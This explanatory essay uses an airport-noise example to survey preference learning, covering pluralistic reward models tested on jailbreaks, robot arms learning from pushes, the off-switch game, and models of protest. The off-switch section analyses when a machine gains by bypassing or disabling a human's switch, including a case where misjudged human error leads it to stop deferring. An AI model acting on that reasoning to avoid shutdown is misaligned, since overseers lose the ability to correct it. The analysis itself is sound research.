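A reward model can preserve disagreement by predicting a range of scores for each answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models to do this on a dataset in which some raters had judged how helpful answers were and others how harmless, without including which standard each rater had used. They then tested the models on "jailbreaks", prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25.1 per cent of these prompts. Their best version cut this to 13.4 per cent by judging each answer by the bottom of its range, so that an answer some raters would strongly object to scored badly. Its accuracy in recognising the more helpful answer to ordinary prompts fell slightly, from 68.2 to 66.2 per cent.

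The improvement came from the decision to give the objections extra weight. When the same reward model predicted a range but scored answers by the middle of that range, it gave the harmful answer a higher score 32.1 per cent of the time, which was worse than the ordinary model.

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) identifies another problem. Comparisons alone can't determine both an answer's average score and how much people disagree about it. If 90 per cent of raters prefer one answer, the average scores may be close together with little disagreement, or far apart with a lot of it. The paper proposes also labelling some answers as good, normal or bad. Few datasets contain such labels, so the method uses another AI model to supply them cheaply, which makes the estimate of human disagreement depend partly on that model's judgements.

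*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) instead estimates a separate reward function for each rater. It builds these functions from a few shared components, weighted differently for each rater, so that it doesn't need huge amounts of data from everyone. At the airport, the components might be money and quiet, with the ninety households putting most of their weight on money and the ten on quiet. A later stage assembles a jury from these simulated raters. The method is so far a proof of concept, and it requires the developer to keep track of who gave which rating, which anonymous datasets don't allow.

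Someone still has to decide what to do about the disagreement. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes a method that sorts raters into groups and maximises the score of whichever group does worst. This method would reject the extra flight in the airport's offer because the ten households lose by it, however many others gain. A chatbot can sometimes avoid the choice by giving different users different answers, but an airport can't, because everyone near the runway hears the same flights.

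### Telling preferences from mistakes

Knowing who gave each answer doesn't show whether the answer reflects what the person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer could learn about someone's preferences from watching everything she does. They model a person as a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns what she wants into behaviour and contains all her biases. The observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both from it.

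A resident who refuses every rebate the airport offers may want quiet and be good at getting it. She may instead love the sound of aircraft and always choose the opposite of what she wants, or she may not care at all and refuse out of habit. All three explanations predict the same refusals. Asking her wouldn't show which is correct, because her reply is behaviour too, and someone who always acts against her own wishes would also misreport them.

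Armstrong and Mindermann show that any reward function fits any behaviour if the observer can choose any planner. Their proof uses a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the person wants.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do with this sort of problem, doesn't help here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Reversing both the reward function and the planner takes only a few extra symbols, so the explanation that the resident loves noise and always chooses badly is almost as simple as the explanation that she wants quiet. The explanation that she wants nothing and just behaves as she does is simpler than any realistic account of her wishes and biases. This part of the argument isn't a full proof, because program length depends on the programming language,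 and someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation was the shortest.

People rule out the possibility that the resident loves noise because they assume that others mostly pursue what they want and make certain familiar kinds of mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and argue that observation alone can't supply them. The Bradley-Terry model also includes a normative assumption, that people choose what they prefer more often than not. That's usually sensible, but the analyst who applied the model to the airport also assumed that everyone shared a single preference, which the votes didn't show.

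Some economists go further and try to work out what people would choose if they reasoned perfectly. They treat some of a person's inconsistent choices as mistakes, reconstruct what the person would have preferred without those mistakes, and judge policies by the reconstructed preferences. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) criticises this approach.

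The difficulty is knowing which choice was the mistake. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and others, students who could choose between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who had already been given the mug wanted $7.12 to sell it. Owning a mug seems a poor reason to value it more than twice as highly, but that doesn't make either figure the true one. An airport would face the same question if residents would pay little for a quiet night but demand a lot to give one up, and it would benefit from calling the higher figure irrational.

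Supporters of purification can reply that a person's true preference is whatever they would choose with full information, unlimited attention and perfect self-control. Infante and colleagues test this with the example of Joe, who picks cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is nearer the front of the counter. They then imagine a SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but none of his mental limits. The SuperReasoner knows exactly how much pleasure the cake would give him and how much good the fruit would do him, but this may not establish that one is better overall. If it doesn't, he makes no error of reasoning by taking whichever is in front. An economist who insists that Joe has a true preference is assuming that there is a perfectly rational chooser inside him, and psychology gives no reason to believe there is.

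Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above*, defends purification without this inner chooser. On this view, purification means removing conflicts between a person's attitudes so that they fit together. That answers the complaint about psychology, but there can be several ways to remove a conflict, and somebody still has to choose between them. The mug's owner, for example, would be consistent at either $3.12 or $7.12.

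Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are mistakes. Energy companies often sell the same electricity under different tariffs, and many customers fail to pick the cheapest because the tariffs are complicated. It is reasonable to treat this as an error because the electricity is identical and customers surely want to pay less. People can also correct themselves. The statistician Leonard Savage at first gave the inconsistent answers to Allais's gambles, then laid the prizes out as numbered lottery tickets and decided that consistency mattered more to him than his first reaction.

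In both cases, there is a reason to call the choice a mistake other than that it is unusual or inconvenient. An airport has such a reason if a resident misread "one flight fewer" as "one flight more", or if she changes her answer once somebody explains the question, but not merely because ninety of her neighbours answered differently.

### Survey answers that economists throw out

Economists often estimate the value of things that nobody sells, such as a wetland or a quiet night, by asking people what they would pay for them. Some people reject the question. They may say that the polluter should pay, that they already have a right to the thing, or that it has no price. Economists call these answers "protest responses". A survey typically asks anyone who offers nothing to explain why. Analysts keep an answer as a "true zero" if the reason suggests that the thing is worth nothing to that person,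 and they usually delete the protest responses.

Protest responses are common. *Determinants of protest responses in environmental valuation* (Meyerhoff and Liebe, 2010) analysed 254 samples from 157 studies and found an average protest share of about 18 per cent, with a high of 59 per cent. *A meta-study investigating the sources of protest behaviour in stated preference surveys* (Mørkbak, Olsen and Meyerhoff, 2010) combined ten surveys with 22,049 respondents in total and found an overall share of 13.7 per cent. The share ranged from 3.1 per cent in a survey about safer chicken fillets to 55.7 per cent in one about protecting the Wadden Sea from rising water. Recent surveys find similar shares. In *Economic benefits of aquatic invasive species management in freshwater systems*, a 2026 study, 16 per cent of general residents gave a protest response and 54 per cent voted to pay. Excluding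 the protesters would raise the share voting to pay to 64 per cent.

The line between a true zero and a protest can be odd. *Threatened Bird Valuation in Australia* asked about a fund for threatened birds and counted anyone who said they couldn't afford to donate, even someone who loved birds, as a true zero, meaning that they placed no value on the fund. These people made up 37 per cent of those who gave nothing.

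Economists have a reasonable argument for deleting protesters' answers. A resident who says "the airport should pay" hasn't said what quiet is worth to her, and recording her answer as zero would be false. But deleting her answer also involves a guess, because an analyst who multiplies the average of the remaining answers by the whole population assigns that average to the protesters too.

Suppose the airport asks each household what it would pay for one fewer flight. The ninety outlying households each offer 0.05, and the ten under the flight path refuse to pay for something they think the airport owes them. If the analyst leaves out the ten refusals, the average is 0.05 and the airport runs fifteen flights, as it did when it used the median. If she records them as zeros, the average falls to 0.045 and the airport runs fifteen or sixteen.

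Real protesters aren't necessarily the people with the most to lose, so deleting them can raise or lower an estimate. Mørkbak and colleagues found that the chance of a protest response rose by about 1.8 percentage points with each decade of age, and that people with lower incomes were slightly more likely to protest. Deleting protesters therefore reduces the share of older and poorer people in the sample. Surveys that proposed a tax had about 7 percentage points fewer protests than those that proposed other ways of paying, other things being equal, so some protesters may be objecting to how they would pay rather than to the project.

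Mørkbak and colleagues suggest that some older people protest because the questions are hard. Frey and Pirscher (2019), in *Distinguishing protest responses in contingent valuation*, found little sign of confusion when they asked 1,335 people in Germany how much extra they would pay for products from better-treated farm animals. Many protesters gave moral reasons. Frey and Pirscher asked everyone to explain their answers, including those willing to pay. They classified 32 per cent of the sample as protesters, but only 8 per cent both protested and offered nothing. The usual practice of questioning only people who offer nothing would therefore have missed three quarters of the protesters. Most respondents came from a university mailing list, so the percentages may not hold for the wider public.

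A fairer method would be to report how many people protested and why, and then show how the result changes under different assumptions about what they would lose. Meyerhoff and Liebe found that most studies don't adequately report how they identified and treated protesters. Protesters' reasons can be useful even when they aren't converted into numbers. *Long-term evolution of preferences for conservation projects in the Seto Inland Sea* argues that the reasons people gave for protesting show policymakers when to rethink how they carry out a project, which an estimate of its value wouldn't reveal.

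### Complaints from a few callers

A small number of people make most of the complaints about airport noise. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Responding to the Nation's Aviation Noise Concerns, 2025* reports that the agency received 26,390 complaints and inquiries that year from 6,947 people, and that 168 of them accounted for 62 per cent of the total. One person in Denton, Texas, complained 3,387 times, about nine times a day. At Heathrow in 2017, ten people made more than half of the 79,000 noise complaints, according to City A.M.'s *More than half of Heathrow's 79,000 noise complaints*.

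Some commentators conclude that airports should pay less attention to complaints. Quartz's *A handful of cranky people risk making air travel costlier* quotes a researcher who co-wrote a study of American airports and summed up its findings as "We are letting crazy people make our airport noise policy". Two people at a single address made 78 per cent of the complaints about Washington's Reagan National Airport in 2015. John Stewart, who chaired a campaign group against noise from Heathrow, called the frequent callers there "very desperate individuals", and the number of calls is consistent with either description.

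An airport is right not to count 3,387 complaints from one person as 3,387 people complaining. It can count each person once without deciding whether the caller is unreasonable. It should also keep the individual complaints, because each may record a different flight, and a sudden rise in complaints could show that a route has moved.

The regulator didn't reply to 17,403 of the complaints it received in 2025 because it considered them repeats or ineligible for a response. That's defensible if the caller has already had an answer and nothing has changed. But the noise bothers more people than the 168 who call most often. The other 6,779 complained fewer than twice each on average, and surveys of noise show that most people who live with it never complain.

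## Intervention treated as a disturbance or as information

When the aviation regulator files a complaint as a repeat and doesn't reply, it has decided that the call contains no new information. Engineers who build robots to work beside people face a similar decision. If someone pushes a robot arm while it carries a cup, its software can treat the push as a disturbance, like a gust of wind, or as evidence that the arm was carrying the cup the wrong way. A blockade of the airport's access road raises the same question, but researchers can write both interpretations of a push on a robot arm as equations and test them.

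### How a robot arm absorbs a push

Impedance control is the most common way to make a robot arm respond safely to touch. The arm follows a planned path as if a spring and a damper, like the one that slows a closing door, connected it to the point where it should be. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, used a simple version:

motor force = K × (planned position − actual position) + B × (planned speed − actual speed)

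K is the stiffness of the imaginary spring and B is the strength of the damper. Suppose K is 100 newtons per metre and a woman presses down on the arm with a steady 20 newtons, about the weight of a two-litre bottle of water. The arm settles 20 centimetres below its path, where the spring pushes back with equal force. When she lets go, the arm returns to its path. With a lower K, it would give way more easily but still return.

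Returning to the original plan is the right response if a person bumped into the robot's arm by accident. If she pushed the arm because it was carrying a cup too high above the table, she has to keep pushing until the arm has finished. Other robots stop when pushed, or go limp while a person guides them, but Losey and colleagues point out that these also resume their original plan afterwards.

### How a push can change the objective

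Losey and colleagues keep the spring and the damper but let the push change the path. They assume that the person wants the robot to maximise a reward:

θ·φ − λ‖u‖²

Here φ is a list of features, measurements of things she might care about, such as how close the cup is to the table, each scaled from 0 to 1. θ is a list of weights, one for each feature, and θ·φ is the sum of each feature multiplied by its weight. u is the force she applies, ‖u‖² is the square of its size, and λ is a positive number that sets how much her effort counts against the total. The robot has the list of features but doesn't know the right weights.

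To learn the weights, the software needs a model of why people push. If it treats pushes as random, the probability of a push doesn't depend on what the person wants, so no push can change its estimate. Losey and colleagues instead use a form of the Boltzmann model, in which people are more likely to make pushes that improve the reward.

The exact calculation would take too long while someone has a hand on the arm, so they approximate it. Suppose the arm starts with a weight of 0 on closeness to the table.

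1. The software plans the best path under its current weights. Since closeness to the table counts for nothing, the path runs high above it.
2. The woman pushes the arm down. The software bends the planned path smoothly in the direction of her push, keeping both ends fixed, and treats the result as the path she wanted.
3. It adds up each feature along both paths. Say closeness to the table totals 4 on the original path and 6 on the bent one.
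4. It adds the difference, multiplied by a learning rate α, to the old weight. If α is 0.1, the new weight is 0 + 0.1 × (6 − 4) = 0.2.
5. It plans a new path with the new weight, and the arm follows that path under impedance control.

The fourth step chooses a new weight that makes her path score well above the robot's without moving too far from the old estimate. In the example, the software maximises 2θ − θ²/(2 × 0.1). This is largest when its slope, 2 − θ/0.1, is zero, which gives θ = 0.2. If α were 0, the weight would never change and the method would be ordinary impedance control.

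The arm could follow the bent path without learning any weights, but the correction would then not carry over to the next table. An arm that has learned to give weight to staying close to one table will also keep low over another. In a simulation in which a person wanted the arm to keep coffee away from a laptop, the learning arm followed the preferred route by itself after four corrections, while an arm that only bent its path needed more corrections.

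### Whether people could teach the arm

Losey and colleagues tested the method with ten people at the University of California, Berkeley, all of whom had technical backgrounds. Each participant tried three tasks, twice with the learning arm and twice with an arm under ordinary impedance control. In one task the arm tilted a cup that should have stayed upright, in another it carried the cup too high, and in the third it carried the cup over a laptop.

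Participants pushed less hard and for less time when the arm learned, and the arm did the tasks better. On a seven-point scale, they rated its understanding of what they wanted at 5.10, against 1.70 for the arm that didn't learn. They also rated it as more collaborative, at 4.80 against 1.80, but not as more predictable. One participant said that a hard enough push sometimes seemed to make it "fall into another mode".

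The gap in perceived understanding isn't surprising, since one statement participants rated was that the robot had learned from their corrections, and only one of the arms could learn. The reduction in force is better evidence. But the researchers had no way to measure a participant's private preferences, so they chose the correct path for every task and showed it to participants beforehand. The study therefore shows that people can teach an arm an objective that someone else has given them. The arm also had a feature for whatever was wrong in each task, so it only had to learn one weight.

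### Accidental corrections

Someone who pushes the arm down to lower a cup may also tilt the cup. The update rule changes the weight of every feature that differs between the original path and the corrected one, so the arm would also learn to tilt the cup, which she would then have to correct. Losey and colleagues propose changing only one weight per push, the one for the feature that changed most. If her push raises closeness to the table by 2 and tilt by 0.5, the software changes only the weight for closeness to the table. If the same push raises tilt by 3, it changes only the tilt weight, even if she pushed to bring the cup closer to the table.

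In a simulation, this remedy cut the average number of moments when a clumsy person had to correct the arm from 5.24 to 3.56. Twelve people then tried both rules on a real arm. When the arm had the wrong weights for both height and tilt, changing one weight at a time brought it closer to the right ones. When only the height was wrong, the results were mixed, because the remedy protected the tilt but left the arm with a worse height. In both tasks, participants using the remedy less often taught the arm the opposite of what they intended, but how hard and how long they pushed did not differ significantly.

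The remedy treats one part of a push as information and ignores the rest. An airport does much the same when it receives a letter about night flights, traffic and rude staff and records only a complaint about aircraft noise.

### When people step in, and when they don't

Some methods for learning from corrections also treat the absence of a correction as approval. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to doubt this. Each of 60 people supervised a robot arm through 64 attempts to put coloured shapes into matching holes. Left alone, the arm would have succeeded in 75 per cent of attempts for half the participants and 25 per cent for the others. The researchers falsely told everyone that the arm was learning from them.

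People tended to withhold corrections that the incompetent robot arm needed and to give the competent arm corrections it didn't need, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Software that interprets silence as approval could therefore wrongly record approval of the robots that most need correcting. An airport's complaints line may have the same problem, because residents who have given up on the airport call as rarely as residents who are content.

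The timing of an intervention can also be informative. In *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) analysed 3,585 corrections that 120 people made to a robot arm as it moved a shape towards a hole. They predicted interventions better from seven features of the arm's motion, including whether it was heading towards the right hole, than from the efficiency of its path alone. They also estimated where a person wanted the shape to go more accurately when they considered the timing of her correction as well as where she first gripped the arm and which way she moved it. This advantage disappeared when they included corrections made in the last tenth of the planned movement. Timing also added nothing to estimates made after the person had let go, because by then the arm was usually at the hole.

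Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, turned 876 corrections into comparisons between pairs of movements. One set of comparisons assumed that the person liked the arm's behaviour less and less until she intervened, and the other assumed that she preferred her corrected movement to the one it replaced. The first set was good for predicting when someone would intervene, and the second for working out her goal. A model that combined them did well at both, even for people whose corrections were not in its training data.

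Both 2026 studies analysed recorded corrections but didn't use the results to steer a robot, so they don't show whether doing so would reduce how often people have to push it.

### Objections that no feature can express

All this assumes the software has a feature for whatever the person cares about. Suppose the airport's model contains only the number of flights, and residents blockade the access road because six of the ten flights land between two and four in the morning. Their objection can change only the weight on the number of flights. The airport cuts two early evening flights, but the six night flights remain, so the residents return the following week.

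Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, try to make a robot detect this problem. Their software estimates the weights together with β, the Boltzmann model's measure of how reliably people choose what they prefer. When no set of weights explains a push well, the estimate of β falls and the push has less effect on what the robot learns. An earlier paper, *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), found that giving unexplained pushes less effect reduced unintended learning, while the robot still responded well to pushes it could explain. The method didn't enable the robot to identify the missing feature.

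A low β can mean that the robot lacks a feature or that the person is pushing at random. Suppose the software starts by treating purposeful and random pushing as equally likely. A purposeful person would make a certain downward push only 1 per cent of the time under any weights the software can consider, while a person pushing at random would make it 10 per cent of the time. After one such push, the software puts the probability that she is pushing at random at 91 per cent, and after two at 99 per cent. Each time someone repeats an objection because it had no effect, the software becomes more confident that she is pushing at random.

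Bobu and colleagues sensibly interpret a low β as a fault in the robot's model rather than in the person. A designer could check this by looking for a pattern in the unexplained pushes, since random pushes wouldn't keep going the same way. But Bobu and colleagues admit that the existing features will sometimes explain a push fairly well even when the person cares about something else, and the robot then mistakes the effect of the missing feature for slight noise. This error becomes more likely as the robot considers a richer set of objectives, and only a lot more human input can reveal it.

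Verbal corrections can help when physical pushes are ambiguous. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes a system that updates its set of features when someone corrects it in ordinary language. The researchers combined participants' verbal corrections with experts' demonstrations on a real robot arm. By the end of the corrections, the system had learned the intended reward, while rival methods got worse as they accumulated irrelevant features. Here too, the researchers had chosen the reward and showed participants the resulting movement. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) tests whether people give more useful demonstrations when a robot explains its limitations in terms of features.

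An airport could use residents' letters to add "flights between two and four" to its model in the same way. It would be harder to add the objection that the airport has no right to set the schedule, because that objection isn't about any feature of the schedule.

### The off-switch game

A person can correct a machine only if the machine lets her. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) work out when a machine designed to serve someone has a reason to let her switch it off. The machine is considering an action but is uncertain whether it would benefit her. It can bypass the switch and act immediately, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for her decision. Switching the machine off has a value of 0 for her.

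Suppose the action is worth +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4. Acting immediately is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average. If the machine waits for a person who always allows a good action and stops a bad one, waiting is worth 0.6. If she errs with probability e, she allows a good action with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so waiting is worth 0.6(1 − e) − 0.4e = 0.6 − e. Waiting is then better than acting immediately only if e is below 0.4.

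The table compares this machine with one that is 90 per cent sure that its action is good.

| How often the person errs | 60% sure: waiting | 60% sure: acting | 90% sure: waiting | 90% sure: acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 10% | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 30% | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

A machine that estimates its action is probably good should wait for a person only if the person is wrong less often than the machine would be by acting. If it estimates a 99 per cent chance that the action is good, the person must err less than 1 per cent of the time.

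If a person errs half the time when deciding whether to switch a machine off, her decision carries no information about whether its action is worthwhile. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that a machine gains nothing by waiting for a person if its designer models her as part of the environment, pressing the switch with a fixed probability whatever the action is worth. The machine always does at least as well by taking the better of two options, acting or switching itself off. The more of her behaviour the model attributes to chance, the less the machine gains by letting her intervene.

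They also derive a formula for a machine whose beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

advantage of waiting = σ² × R − |μ| × C

C is the probability that the person overrules the machine's best guess, and R measures how much more likely she is to allow an action as its value rises. The term |μ| × C is the loss the machine would expect if something unrelated to the action's value, such as lightning, operated the switch. Waiting for her decision is better than following the best guess when the machine's uncertainty and R are together large enough to outweigh this loss. If she is on average more likely to stop better actions, R is negative and waiting is never better.

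Sometimes a machine shouldn't wait for a person's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to give the child a big red off switch. A designer could always encourage waiting by making the machine less certain, but a machine will be less useful if it is more uncertain than the evidence justifies. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also describes the result as a fine balance between the machine's uncertainty and the person's irrationality.

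The game covers a single decision, and the person's choice is the machine's only source of information about what the action is worth. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that if the machine had another source, it might do better to disable the switch, use that source and then decide for itself.

Missing features could also weaken the case for waiting. Suppose a person decides wrongly 5 per cent of the time, and another 40 per cent of the time decides correctly for a reason that none of the machine's features captures. If the machine estimated her error rate by checking her past decisions against its own features, it could count both kinds of decision as mistakes and arrive at 45 per cent. That is above the 40 per cent limit in the example above, so the machine would stop waiting for her, although her true error rate is 5 per cent.

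### Mistakes, opponents and campaigns

In the game, the person with the switch is also the person the machine serves, and she makes an error when her decision goes against her own interests. At the airport, the person with the switch may not be someone the software serves. If scheduling software serves only the airport, a resident who stops a profitable flight in order to sleep has made an error by the software's standard, however carefully she considered it. The software would have no reason to wait for her decision, and giving it one would require changing whose interests it serves, not studying her decisions more closely.

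Learning from interventions also lets people deliberately mislead the learner. Accidental pushes tend to cancel out if they are independent. Suppose α is 0.1 and each of 100 pushes changes a feature's total by 1, up or down at random. The weight will typically end up about 1 away from where it started. If a saboteur pushes the same way every time, the weight will end up 10 away. Changing one weight at a time won't stop him, because he can choose pushes that mainly affect one feature. He can also watch how the arm responds and change his tactics.

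Losey and colleagues assume that once the person's objective is fixed, each push is independent of the others, though they mention later work on sequences of connected corrections. Connected corrections can be sincere. Five hundred residents may send the airport the same letter because a campaign group wrote it for them, because the same aircraft woke them all, or both. Counting the letters as five hundred independent judgements would exaggerate the evidence for whatever the group chose to emphasise, while counting them as one would ignore 499 people who cared enough to sign. The airport could instead ask a sample of the signatories what they object to. A rule that discounts repeated pushes in one direction would hinder the saboteur, but also anyone with a good reason to keep pushing.

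## Models of unrest and models of the people in it

A robot arm learns from a push only after someone has pushed it, but airports, employers and governments often want to know in advance where people will resist. What they learn depends on the kind of model they use. A forecast estimates how likely an event such as a strike or blockade is in each place. A simulation contains imaginary people, each with a grievance and a rule for when to act on it. A record lists the decisions real people have objected to and who made each one.

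| Kind of model | A question it can answer | A remedy it can express |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Where is a protest most likely? | Send managers, negotiators or police there first |
| Simulation | How would protest change if arrests or hardship increased? | Change one of the quantities in the agents' rule |
| Record of objections | What do people object to, and who decided it? | Change the decision, or change who makes it |

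An airport might learn from a forecast that a blockade is most likely on the first weekend of the summer holidays. The forecast wouldn't include the kind of detail that goes into a record, such as residents' anger about six flights between two and four in the morning.

### Scoring places for trouble

Business Insider reported in April 2020 that Whole Foods, Amazon's grocery chain, kept a map of its 510 stores coloured by how likely their workers were to join or form a union. Each store's score combined more than two dozen measures, including staff turnover, racial diversity, calls to a tip line, safety violations, distance to the nearest union office, and local unemployment and poverty. According to company documents that Business Insider described, the aim was to direct resources to high-risk stores before problems grew.

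Some of these measures describe things workers might object to, such as an unsafe workplace. Others predict a union for different reasons. A nearby union office, for example, makes organising easier but isn't a reason to join a union. A manager could lower the store's score by fixing the safety problems or by hiring people less inclined to organise, so a lower score doesn't show whether workers have less to complain about or are less able to act on their complaints.

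Heatmap Pro, a subscription service from the American climate news company Heatmap, similarly forecasts for developers how communities will feel about new energy projects and data centres. It also tracks local fights over such projects and helps developers plan campaigns to win residents over. A developer who uses the forecast to pick a site treats local opinion as a parameter, but if she then uses the service to plan a campaign there, local opinion becomes a decision variable.

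Forecasts like these are hard to check. Between Amazon's purchase of Whole Foods in 2017 and early 2025, only one of the chain's stores, in Philadelphia, voted for a union, so there are almost no events to compare with the scores. Acting on a forecast also makes it harder to check. If a firm sends managers to every high-risk store and no union forms, the managers may have prevented one, or the forecast may have been wrong. A developer who avoids every high-risk county will never find out whether residents there would have objected. The best test would use disputes that happened before anyone acted on the scores and that the modeller had not used to build them.

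There is still a good argument for putting a price on conflict. For *Conflict translates environmental and social risk into business costs*, Franks, Davis and colleagues (2014) interviewed finance, legal and sustainability staff in mining, oil and gas, and analysed 50 projects around the world. They found that companies failed to account for the full cost of conflict with local communities. One large mine that cost $3–5 billion to build reportedly lost about $20 million for each week that conflict delayed production.

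At that rate, spending $30 million to protect a village's water would pay for itself if it prevented a two-week blockade. A manager who already wanted to protect the water can show this figure to a finance department that would have ignored an appeal to fairness, and the villagers benefit whatever the department's motives.

However, under this calculation the firm has a reason to listen only to people who can cost it money. A village too far from the mine road to block it has a conflict cost of zero, however dirty its water is. By this measure, the same $30 million would also be well spent on guards who kept the road open. Franks and colleagues discuss the perverse results of relying too heavily on costs, and suggest that the figures work best alongside a company's values.

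### A rule for when to protest

Simulations give the people inside them some reason to protest. The best known is Joshua Epstein's model of civil violence, from 2002, whose rules Ormazábal, Urbina and colleagues (2022) set out in *Phase diagram in a one-dimensional civil disorder model*. Each simulated citizen has a hardship H and a risk aversion R, which the software picks at random between 0 and 1. All citizens live under the same authority, whose legitimacy L also lies between 0 and 1. A citizen's grievance is H(1 − L), so a given hardship causes less grievance under a more legitimate authority. She protests if

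H(1 − L) − N > T

where T is a threshold that is the same for everyone and N is her risk. N equals R multiplied by her chance of arrest, which is

1 − exp(−2.3 × officers / protesters)

She counts only the officers and protesters in her neighbourhood and includes herself among the protesters. Her chance of arrest is 90 per cent with one officer for each protester, and 40 per cent with two officers and nine protesters.

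Suppose H is 0.8, R is 0.5, L is 0.5 and T is 0.1, and the citizen sees two officers and nine protesters. Her grievance is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 and her risk is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The difference of 0.2 is above the threshold T, so she protests. The authority could keep her at home in several ways.

| Change | Grievance | Risk | Grievance minus risk | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | Protests |
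| More police raise N to 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.05 | Stays at home |
| Legitimacy rises to 0.7 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.04 | Stays at home |
| Hardship falls to 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.05 | Stays at home |

An authority that counted protesters would see the same result from extra police, higher legitimacy or lower hardship. But extra police leave her grievance at 0.4, while either of the other changes reduces it. Even with those changes, she stays at home partly because of the police who were already there. If nobody could arrest her, legitimacy would have to rise to 0.875 to keep her at home.

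Her decision also depends on what others do. With one officer and one other protester, her risk is 0.34 and she stays at home. With two other protesters, her risk drops to 0.27 and she joins them. A protest can therefore spread or collapse even if nobody's grievance changes.

Police officers pick protesters at random from their neighbourhoods and jail them, for up to 30 time steps in the version Ormazábal and colleagues describe. A released citizen becomes passive again, with the same hardship and under the same authority as before. If the police have gone by then, she will protest again.

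Ormazábal and colleagues also ran the model without police. With the threshold T at 0.1, protesters were in the majority until legitimacy reached 0.8, because at that level only the half of the population with a hardship above 0.5 protests. Everyone stayed at home once legitimacy reached 0.9, because even the greatest possible hardship then produces a grievance of only 0.1, which isn't above the threshold.

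They describe this behaviour as a principle of minimum grievance, but what they call the energy of the whole population depends only on how many neighbours are in the same state. The name fits a world without police, where everyone stays at home only if nobody's grievance exceeds the threshold. With police, the energy would also be low if almost everyone stayed at home with grievances as high as ever.

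Epstein's model is useful for seeing how fear and numbers interact. An airport could use it to explore how many officers would keep an access road open, but not to decide which flights to cancel, because hardship (H) is a single number that doesn't record what the hardship is. Legitimacy (L) is also a single number, and in the basic model the user sets it, so a fair election and a successful propaganda campaign would look identical if both raised it to 0.7. Some later versions let legitimacy respond to events in the simulation, but that doesn't settle whether the authority has earned it.

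### What happens after a protest fails

People in Epstein's basic model don't learn from earlier protests. Thomas, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Repeated and incontrovertible collective action failure leads to protester disengagement and radicalisation*, simulated people whose attitudes change as their movement succeeds or fails. All of them start as active protesters using conventional methods, such as petitions and peaceful demonstrations. Each round then has five steps:

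1. The authority announces that the protest has succeeded or failed.
2. Some people reinterpret a failure as a success, perhaps because they built a movement even though no law changed. The more committed they are, the more likely they are to do this.
3. Those who still see a failure can change their minds if enough of their contacts see a success.
4. Each person's view of the result changes how detached she feels from the movement, how willing she is to try new tactics, how strong her moral conviction is and how much energy she has.
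5. She stays at home if her detachment is greater than the average of the other three. If her willingness to try new tactics is greater than the average of her conviction and energy, she switches between conventional and radical methods, such as sabotage or civil disobedience.

Suppose a woman's detachment is 0.6, her willingness to try new tactics 0.3, her moral conviction 0.8 and her energy 0.4. The last three average 0.5, which is less than her detachment, so she stays at home. Her willingness to try new tactics is below 0.6, the average of her conviction and energy, so she doesn't switch methods. If her last protest was radical, Thomas and colleagues call her a latent radical, someone who is inactive but would use radical methods if she protested again.

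They compared two societies of 1,000 people over 10,000 rounds. In one, the authority announced failure 20 per cent of the time and people could easily reinterpret a failure. In the other, it announced failure 80 per cent of the time and people found a failure hard to reinterpret.

| Share of the population at the end | Responsive authority | Unresponsive authority |
|---|---|---|
| Largest group | 48% inactive, favouring conventional methods | 79% inactive, favouring radical methods |
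| Active, conventional methods | 14% | 14% |
| Active, alternating between methods | 31% | Few |

At least 45 per cent of people were protesting against the responsive authority, and at most 21 per cent against the unresponsive one. Judging the authorities by the number of protesters would therefore wrongly favour the unresponsive one. A forecast based only on past protests could make the same error and rate the society under the unresponsive authority as safer.

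Failure alone doesn't produce this result. If people can easily reinterpret failures, most of those who stay active or sympathetic avoid settling on radical methods, even when the authority keeps refusing them. Latent radicals made up between 60 and 87 per cent of the population when the authority announced failure at least 55 per cent of the time and the threshold for reinterpreting a failure was at least 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1.

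An authority could therefore prevent latent radicalism in the model by granting what protesters want, letting them talk to one another, or helping them believe they have won. The model represents success only as an announcement and includes no demand that the authority could meet or refuse, so a real concession has the same effect as a convincing claim to have made one.

Thomas and colleagues based the changes in attitude on nine experiments with 1,663 participants, which is better evidence than most simulations of protest have. But the participants only imagined using conventional or radical tactics, and were then told that their movement had succeeded or failed. Their one-time answers may be a poor guide to how people would change over thousands of rounds. The simulated authority also can't learn from protests, and there is no opposing movement.

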